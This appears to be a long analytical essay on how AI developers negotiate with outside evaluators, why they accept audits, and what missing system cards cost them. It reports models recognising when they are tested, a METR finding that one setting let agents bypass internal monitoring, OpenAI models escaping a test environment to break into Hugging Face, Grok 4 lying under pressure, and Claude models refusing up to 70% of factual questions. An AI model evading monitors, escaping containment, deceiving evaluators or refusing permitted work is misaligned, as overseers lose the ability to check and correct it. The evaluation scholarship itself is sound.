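The companies could also play evaluators off against each other, or at least choose the one they preferred. In April 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. Britain was the first country to get an agreement on early access, but this doesn't help it much if testing in a developer's home country reassures customers and officials nearly as well, because the developer then loses little by refusing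 the British test.

Knight's theory fits what happened next fairly well. When Anthropic began publishing AISI's testing times, they were about a week or less, short enough not to disrupt a launch. But nobody has published details of the negotiations, and AISI may not have asked for much more time, since it had built its tools by then and could do more in a week than in early 2024.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

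Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo, and included an explanation in the system card that Apollo had helped to write. Apollo's preliminary tests had found no serious misalignment, meaning no sign that the model was pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have meant much. Apollo thought that learning more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no assessment and asked readers not to treat its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

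The bargaining example treats every day of testing as equally useful, which doesn't fit this case. Suppose instead that the evaluator needs 12 days to build a test the model won't recognise, and gets no value from less time. A developer with a breakdown payoff of 20 won't accept more than 10 days, so the two can't agree on a useful test, even though both would have liked one.

AISI had only three working days with the same model, but it did report results. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instances of this in its tests. It also warned that the model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions in AISI's tests, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. But when AISI showed it pairs of conversations and asked which one was a test, the model was right 80%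 of the time. AISI and Apollo thus had similar worries about the model, but only AISI considered its results worth reporting, with a warning attached.

Apollo's decision shows that an evaluator that can't get more time still has some power, because it can refuse to let a developer use its name for a reassuring result. Apollo's reputation depends on people trusting its findings, so a favourable assessment that later proved wrong could have hurt it more than staying silent did. But the refusal also did Anthropic little harm. The launch went ahead, and the card contained a paragraph saying that the testing was inconclusive. Anthropic added that it was still interested in working with Apollo.

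The case may not be mainly about bargaining. The card's explanation doesn't mention Apollo asking for more time or Anthropic refusing. Nobody knew how to build a test that such a model wouldn't recognise, so an extra month might not have been enough. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra in September, so its refusal in February doesn't seem to have won it more time in later tests, at least not with OpenAI.

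### Costs for smaller developers

If the richest developers have the strongest position in these negotiations, they may also be setting terms that smaller developers find hard to meet. Much of the work of an outside test, such as negotiating the contract, setting up secure access and answering the evaluator's questions, doesn't depend on the size of the company. If this takes five engineers for a month, OpenAI will hardly notice, but a company with 40 engineers will lose an eighth of them just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that more outside access could strain staff capacity even at frontier companies, though they didn't study the strain on smaller ones.

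If every serious developer had to host evaluators with their own accounts and much the same access as employees, large companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could afford it more easily than a start-up could. A large company might even welcome such a requirement. Economists have long studied how firms can gain from rules that raise their own costs if the same rules raise their rivals' costs more.

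There is only weak evidence that norms set by large developers have put small ones at a disadvantage. The practices that large developers have spread most widely cost little. Magic, a start-up, published a safety framework in mid-2024, before Microsoft or Amazon did. Small developers also benefit where large ones have used their bargaining power to keep tests short, since a test that lasts a few days costs them less than one that lasts a month. Those that don't follow these practices haven't suffered much. Mistral, for example, is still in business, although it signed the Seoul commitments and never published a framework.

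Smaller developers may have more trouble finding an evaluator than paying for one. Good evaluators are scarce and have reason to spend their time on the most capable models. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to have independent outside evaluations at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Some lawmakers have tried to spare small companies. For example, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 apply only to large frontier developers.

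### What developers want from evaluators

Developers learn from outside tests, so granting access is more than a favour to the tester. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI fixed problems in the products and retrained some of its classifiers as a result. For this work, OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models that didn't refuse harmful requests, and let it read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checked for misuse. Separately, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take over a user's session in certain conditions. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

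Suppose each day of testing still lowers the developer's payoff by 1 but now also produces findings like these, worth 0.5 to it. An agreement on t days then gives the developer 30 − t/2. With breakdown payoffs of 20 and 0, Nash's solution is 10 days instead of 5. The developer still ends up with 25, and the evaluator gets twice as much. An evaluator that is good at finding flaws can therefore get a longer test without any change in either side's breakdown payoff.

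Expertise may help to explain why AISI has sometimes got its way. Besides keeping no logs of its tests, the companies agreed in 2023 not to make individual testers identify themselves. They would have had little reason to agree if they had wanted nothing from AISI. But the more valuable the tests are to developers, the more likely developers are to hire people to do them in-house. AISI can stay ahead only if it keeps finding problems that the companies' own staff miss, or has knowledge they can't easily get, such as classified information about weapons.

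### Breakdown payoffs that nobody can see

Knight's theory is hard to test on AI developers because most of the terms are private, and neither side has much reason to reveal how badly it needs a deal. Even if the numbers in the example were real, an outsider who knew only that the test lasted 5 days couldn't work out the breakdown payoffs. They could be 20 and 0, 24 and 4, or any other pair with a difference of 20, even though the evaluator would be in a much better position in the second case than in the first.

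If we infer bargaining power from the length of a test, calling the developer strong when it was short and the evaluator strong when it was long, the theory fits every possible result and explains little. A better check is to find something that changed one side's alternatives and see whether the terms then moved in the direction the theory predicts. A law banning the release of untested models would be a good case, because it would sharply lower developers' breakdown payoffs.

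The available comparisons are less clear. CAISI belongs to the government with power over most of the leading developers, so Anthropic should find it harder to refuse CAISI than AISI. CAISI got more time than AISI with Claude Opus 4.6 but slightly less with Opus 4.5. In miclchen's list, METR's time with OpenAI's models rose sharply between o1-preview and GPT-5. OpenAI became much richer over the same period, which should have reduced METR's testing time if money mattered most. OpenAI may have come to value METR's results more, or its launch may just have been less hurried.

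Some developers also seem to give evaluators more than they have to. Anthropic, for example, gave METR a lot of internal information about Claude Mythos 5.1. It could presumably have shared much less and still reported that an outsider had tested the model. Many of Anthropic's staff worry about dangerous AI, so the company may want to know what METR thinks. Anthropic may also have expected other people to trust METR's conclusions more if METR had seen more.

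## Credibility: why a company would let outsiders test its models

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. Its staff have seen the failed tests and the arguments over whether to launch, while customers and officials mostly see what the company publishes. Companies will call their models safe whether or not they have checked them thoroughly, because the claim is easy to make. A careful company therefore has a reason to do something a careless one would avoid, such as letting in an outsider who is free to report what it finds. This might explain why Anthropic gave METR more information about Claude Mythos 5.1 than it seems to have needed to.

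### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. For example, a pilot who reports turbulence has no reason to mislead the pilot behind. But the further their interests diverge, the less the listener can learn. Careful and careless developers both want people to believe that their models are safe, so the claim "our model is safe" doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

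Written promises are slightly better, because critics can quote them later. But as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out, everyone would like to benefit from making a commitment without the burden of keeping it.

The White House commitments offer some evidence on whether companies keep such promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments, which included testing their models internally and externally, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the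 rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average is 53.3% in the results section of the published conference paper, 54% in its abstract and 52% on the publisher's web page. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% according to the abstract. The results section's figure of 22.9% can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, which puts the average at no more than 21%.

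These scores measure what companies disclosed publicly, not what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't describe how would have scored zero, and companies have good security reasons not to describe it. The study also covers only the period to the end of 2024. Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, mainly because many of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

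Companies at the top and bottom of the ranking had signed the same commitments, so a signature did little to distinguish them. The date of signing was more informative, since the seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were already closer to the first group's business practices. If so, an early signature was evidence of a company's existing practices, but making the commitments may not have changed them.

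### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can be more convincing than a promise. Employers can't directly see how able a job applicant is, so they may offer higher wages to people with more education. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises the result, able applicants will get the education and less able ones won't, provided it is sufficiently more costly for the less able. The education doesn't have to teach anything useful, but if it cost everyone the same, it wouldn't separate the two groups, however expensive it was.

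In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied a broader idea of costly signals to AI. It counted public promises to test models as costly signals, because breaking a promise can damage a company's reputation. It also counted sustained verification, which the company has to keep paying for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 5 to a developer. That value might come from talent and customers, which Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected a good reputation for safety to help companies attract. A bad finding does 10 worth of damage if the evaluator publishes it. A careful developer has a 20% chance of a bad finding and a careless one has an 80% chance, so the expected damage from an outside test is 2 for the careful developer and 8 for the careless one.

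Because only careful developers accept the test, customers can infer from a developer's willingness to be tested that it is careful, even before they read the results.

Now suppose developers can block publication. A developer still loses 3.75 from a bad finding, because it has to fix the problem and the finding might leak. The careless developer's expected loss falls from 8 to 3, so it accepts the test too.

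| Developer | Chance of a bad finding | Net gain if the evaluator can publish | Net gain if the developer can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 |
| Careless | 80% | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

When both careful and careless developers accept testing, customers can't tell which type a developer is from the fact that it was tested. If customers realise this, being tested will be worth less than 5. Suppose it is worth 5 multiplied by customers' confidence that the developer is careful, and that three-quarters of developers are careful. If all developers take tests they can block, confidence stays at 75% and being tested is worth 3.75. Both types keep taking the tests, even though customers learn nothing from them, because 3.75 is still more than the test costs either type and customers would take a refusal as a sign of carelessness.

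A company that wants a veto doesn't necessarily have anything to hide, because even a careful developer may prefer one if customers already trust it. Such a developer gains 3 from a test that the evaluator can publish. If customers start out 90% confident in developers, it gains 3.75 (4.5 minus 0.75) from a test it can block.

Higher stakes can also weaken the signal. If being believed were worth 9, the careless developer would accept even a test whose results the evaluator could publish, and would gain 1 on average. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic is under pressure to assure investors that safety problems won't disrupt its planned stock market listing, which could value it at more than $2 trillion. When so much depends on appearing safe, agreeing to a test is equally convincing only if a careless company would risk greater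 losses by agreeing.

One weakness of the example is that it assumes bad findings reflect carelessness, but a dangerous-capability test can produce alarming results simply because the model is capable. In AISI's hardest cyber test, a less capable model from a careless company would have looked safer than GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests of safeguards, monitoring and security fit the theory better.

The example also assumes that people think less of a company that refuses testing. In practice, a published fault may attract more criticism than a missing report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has meaningful consequences.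 If nobody reacts to a bad finding, a careless developer risks little by being tested.

### The terms that decide what a test proves

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a weak one. In the example, an evaluator that missed half the problems would reduce the careless developer's chance of a bad finding from 80% to 40%. The expected cost would fall to 4, so the developer would accept the test even without a veto. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They recommend standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. A developer that decides when a review happens has a similar advantage, because it can invite evaluators when it expects good results.

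Who pays an evaluator matters because the evaluator may not want to upset a client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't fully solve this, because the auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper doesn't endorse any one of these options, but urges progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

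Anthropic now uses both paid and unpaid evaluators. It doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it will pay the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture is big enough not to depend on one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and a damaging report on a leading model could hurt that business.

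Terms on publication vary between agreements, and a developer can weaken a report without having a full veto over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the hardest category to police, because an embarrassing finding can easily be commercially sensitive too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators state whether any redactions affect their conclusions, so that readers at least know when something important is missing.

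A test is most informative about the version tested. If a careless developer could submit an unusually cautious version and release another, it might face no more risk of a bad finding than a careful developer. Something similar happened with a performance ranking in April 2025, when Meta placed high on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. Ordinary development can also make the tested and released versions differ, without any intent to mislead, as when METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors check that the tested system matches the released one. They also propose certificates that lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly.

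### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

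| Level | How the auditors work | What they could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of work, relying heavily on the company's statements | Glaring gaps and basic failures of safeguards | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, relying mainly on direct evidence | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
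| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with access to all company activities | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous monitoring by several teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

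The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time and the top two levels as not yet feasible. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

Paying for an audit at these prices is weak evidence that a company as rich as OpenAI is careful, because a careless company of the same size could easily afford one too. Agreeing to an audit is informative mainly because a careless company risks being exposed. AAL-1 creates that risk for a careless company that is honest with its auditors, but one willing to deceive them might still pass. The higher levels make deception harder, but they also require careful companies to reveal more of their secrets, which could deter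 some of them.

Auditors also need someone to check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would set standards and inspect audits, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments would approve the standards, but private organisations would do most of the auditing, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts.

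### Evaluators inside the company

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks on site at Anthropic testing part of the system the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

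The second assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. OpenAI agreed to extend the visit from two days to six so they could follow up on unanswered questions. But they couldn't query the model involved, and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report.

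Anthropic and OpenAI then promised in September to embed evaluators, and Anthropic promised permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By mid-October, six METR staff members had desks and equipment at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information but can't veto publication. OpenAI had not yet announced its plans for hosting evaluators, according to IT之家. The two promises were similarly easy to make, but Anthropic has since exposed itself to a report it can't block.

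*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses seven choices developers and evaluators must make: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, what terms to agree on, what to publish and whom to tell about serious problems. It recommends starting with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models are pursuing the aims it intended. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious unresolved concerns to the board.

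The paper recommends continuous assessments, partly because company systems change quickly. These would also stop a company from inviting evaluators only when it expected good news. But evaluators who spend months in a company's office may grow close to the people they are assessing, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

Access is of limited use if the company's claims are too vague to check, because a careless developer has little to lose from a test if no result could contradict what it said. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often described the effectiveness of their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or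 if the company gives their findings little weight.

### Exit clauses

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings before publication. The public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to let evaluators in, and the company would still learn about any problems they found. But the company could publish the favourable reports and suppress the others.

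An exit clause is still better than a secret veto, because people can see that a report is missing. If they always assumed the worst, blocking a report would do as much damage as publishing a bad one, and the careless developer's expected cost would return to 8. But the developer could say that the report contained trade secrets or would help attackers, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether this was true. Some people might even be reassured that an independent assessment had taken place, without noticing that nobody had published the results.

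The paper recommends guaranteeing that developers can't block publication. This seems right for any assessment a company uses to reassure the public. An exit clause is easier to defend for a first trial meant mainly to find and fix problems, as long as the company doesn't present the trial as evidence of safety.

### Credibility or expertise?

Companies may invite outsiders to test their models mainly because they need the help. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for outside audits: developers may not fully understand the risks of their own systems, and they have commercial reasons to judge those systems too favourably.

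These two motives should lead to different arrangements. A company that only wants expertise can hire evaluators as ordinary consultants, without naming them or publishing what they find, and would probably use them mainly in areas where its own staff know less. A company that wants people to believe it has to name the evaluators and let them speak freely, and it may invite them to check things its own staff already know.

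Much of the testing before launch fits the expertise explanation. The organisations that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, for example, couldn't add much credibility because they were unnamed. SecureBio's early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra would have been just as useful to OpenAI if SecureBio had never published anything.

Other arrangements are hard to explain unless developers want credibility. METR read an unredacted version of a safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The developer already knew what it had removed, so it didn't need METR's expertise for that. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information. A company could say this without meaning it, but giving up the veto over METR's report is better evidence that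 Anthropic does mean it.

Choosing expert evaluators doesn't show whether a company wants credibility or help finding flaws, because both require expertise. Approval from an evaluator that can't find problems proves little, since a careless developer would get it too. METR's work at Anthropic in March served both purposes, because METR found flaws that the company could fix and later published an account of them.

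The terms of testing reveal more about a company's motives than its choice of evaluator does. A desire for expertise could explain most private testing of safeguards, but not why Anthropic would let METR publish findings that Anthropic can't veto. The clearest test of whether a company wants more than expertise would come if METR published something seriously damaging. A company that wanted only expertise could then end METR's right to publish and keep taking its advice in private.

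## Reputation: what a breach costs

If Anthropic took away METR's right to publish after a damaging report, it would avoid the next report, but people would have less reason to believe what it said about its next model. A company that expects to release many more models may follow a rule that no court enforces, because breaking it once could hurt its credibility at every later release.

### Repeated dealings without a court

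Merchants relied on reputation long before AI companies did. In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean, sent goods to agents overseas who could easily have kept the profits. The economist Avner Greif argued from the traders' surviving letters that they told one another which agents had cheated, so an agent who stole from one merchant lost future work from all of them.

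A developer faces a similar choice at each release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a testing norm earns it 4 per release. Breaking the norm earns it 7 once, because the model comes out sooner, but the developer then loses people's trust and earns only 2 at each later release. Let w be the weight the developer gives to the next release compared with this one, so if w is 0.9, it values a payoff at the next release at nine-tenths of the same payoff now. The weight is lower for a company that is short of money or doubts it will survive to release another model.

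Complying every time is worth 4/(1 − w) in total, and breaking the norm is worth 7 + 2w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when

4 ≥ 7(1 − w) + 2w,

which means that w must be at least 0.6.

If people notice only half of all breaches, the developer still gains 3 straight away, but its expected loss at each later release falls from 2 to 1. The weight then has to be at least 0.75. More generally, suppose a breach gains g at once and costs L at every later release if people notice it, which they do with probability q. Complying pays when

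w ≥ g / (g + qL).

| Situation | Smallest weight at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| People notice every breach and never forgive it | 0.60 |
| People notice half of all breaches | 0.75 |
| People notice one breach in ten | 0.94 |
| People notice every breach, but lost trust costs only 0.5 per release | 0.86 |
| People notice every breach but forgive it after two releases | 0.82 |
| People notice every breach but forgive it after one release | None is high enough |

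A breach therefore damages a company's reputation only if people the company needs notice it, know which company committed it, and care for long enough. It is easy to tell which company is responsible when a document is missing from its website, but harder when someone misuses a model. Trajectory Labs got its working attack by combining Claude Fable 5.1 with a weaker model. If a criminal did the same, outsiders might never learn which developers' models were used.

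Deterrence also depends on how much a developer gains from a breach. If skipping a system card gains it only 0.5, a lasting loss of 0.25 per release is enough to deter any company with a weight of at least 0.67. Skipping a month of outside testing might gain it 3, and the same loss would then deter only a company with a weight above 0.92. Mild criticism could therefore be enough to protect a practice when developers gain little by skipping it, but would have almost no effect when they gain a lot.

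### Three missing cards in 2025

A missing system card is easy to notice, and Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without one in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card. Its excuse was that the release was experimental, but within days it had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published a card 22 days after the release. TIME counted eight pages and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted six, but both found it thin. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detail, reporting "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

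The 60 British parliamentarians who complained in August asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release. That is arguably a more serious lapse than late reporting, and it took five months to become public.

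Google could reasonably defend the timing of the card, because the Seoul commitments oblige companies to report publicly on what their models can do but set no deadline. Its position was weaker on the requirement to explain whether and how governments are involved in testing. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the parliamentarians' letter, none of the reports Google issued up to June named its outside testers or mentioned governments. Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 later that year, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

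For GPT-4.1, which it released in April, OpenAI instead denied that it owed a card at all. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, but GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some of the company's existing models. Developers had no shared rule for how large an improvement required a card, so critics could see that the card was missing but couldn't easily prove a breach.

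SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, soon supplied some of the missing information. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, but the result illustrates why people want a card even for a model that isn't the developer's best. OpenAI never issued one for GPT-4.1. In November it published *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) for an update whose safeguards were largely the same as those of GPT-5. But that update would have been much harder to call unimportant, because it was going to be the main model in ChatGPT.

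xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and gave no explanation at all. It didn't respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

This time researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint and listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that usually publish cards, according to Futurism. Nobody at a rival company is on record making a similar complaint about the missed British tests of 2024. Marks and Barak were speaking for themselves, and their employers stood to gain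 from criticism of xAI, but both appealed to what developers normally do, as one would expect if publishing cards had become a norm among the people who write them.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On 29 August TIME still reported that xAI had published nothing, so either the card went online later than its date suggests or hardly anyone noticed it. It contained things that users might have wanted to know in July. With its safeguards off, Grok 4 scored at least 60% on a test of practical virology on which human experts score 22%. On a test that pressures models to lie, it lied in answer to 43% of the questions, even with instructions to be honest. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. But it reported on the versions "now available", so the card doesn't establish which tests or safeguards were in place on the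 day of release.

### Looking for the cost

There is little evidence that any of the three companies lost a customer, investor or employee over a missing card. On 14 July 2025, five days after Grok 4 came out, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials must have negotiated these well before the launch, but they didn't hold xAI's back. The programmer Willison (2025) warned that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, and mentioned the missing card, but his main complaint was about an earlier Grok model's antisemitic posts that month. A company that behaves badly in several ways at once may well lose business, but nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to the missing card.

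Critics can also punish a company through published ratings. In the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. A C+ for the top company is a weak reward for good behaviour, and there is no sign that xAI's fall reduced its sales.

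Still, xAI changed its behaviour after the criticism. It published model cards for its next two main models on the day they came out, and wrote in *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it had tested both before release. Its record since then has been less consistent.

| Model | Available from | Date on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
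| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, for developers | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* gives the release date for Grok 4.20, and Park's (2026) *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* gives the one for Grok 4.5. Neither is a strong source, so the exact delays are uncertain. California's transparency law had also taken effect by 2026, so reputation isn't the only possible reason for the later cards.

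The content of the cards has changed as well. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) that the card's primary purpose was to describe the model's capabilities. Pages of coding and office benchmarks come before the results on hacking, biology and jailbreaks, some of which are informative. The card began as a warning but now also advertises the model, which makes it easier for the company to keep publishing one.

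Promises that were harder to keep were kept less well. In August 2025 xAI also published the final version of its safety framework, which one critic thought would reduce risk very little (*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*). According to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI broke that policy within weeks by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew relied partly on AI Lab Watch, a small watchdog. To notice this breach, someone had to read the policy and compare it with what xAI had done, and few people had the time or inclination.

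Punishment was also uneven. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. Google took just as long to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no parliamentarians wrote to OpenAI about its delay. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. To predict how much a breach will damage its reputation, a developer has to guess who will take an interest.

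### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Rivals are well placed to catch one another's lapses, because they have the skills and a motive. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that paying developers use, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

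Both companies published unflattering results about each other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. Anthropic found no severe misalignment in OpenAI's models, but it found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Four months after OpenAI declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1, its closest competitor published some of what the card might have contained.

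Neither company risked much in the exercise. The models were already on sale, so no result could delay a launch, and by publication day OpenAI could say that GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses. OpenAI also warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. Each company also had a reason to be polite about the other, since they were publishing on the same day.

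OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and suggested ways to make future rounds easier, but by December 2026 neither company appears to have published a second one. Relations between them may be part of the reason. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Antitrust law is also a concern. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that rivals who share safety information risk breaking it, and that an intermediary could do the sharing for them. METR's assessment of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026 came closer to this use of an intermediary, and it covered internal use, which the 2025 exercise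 had not.

### Companies report their own agents' misconduct

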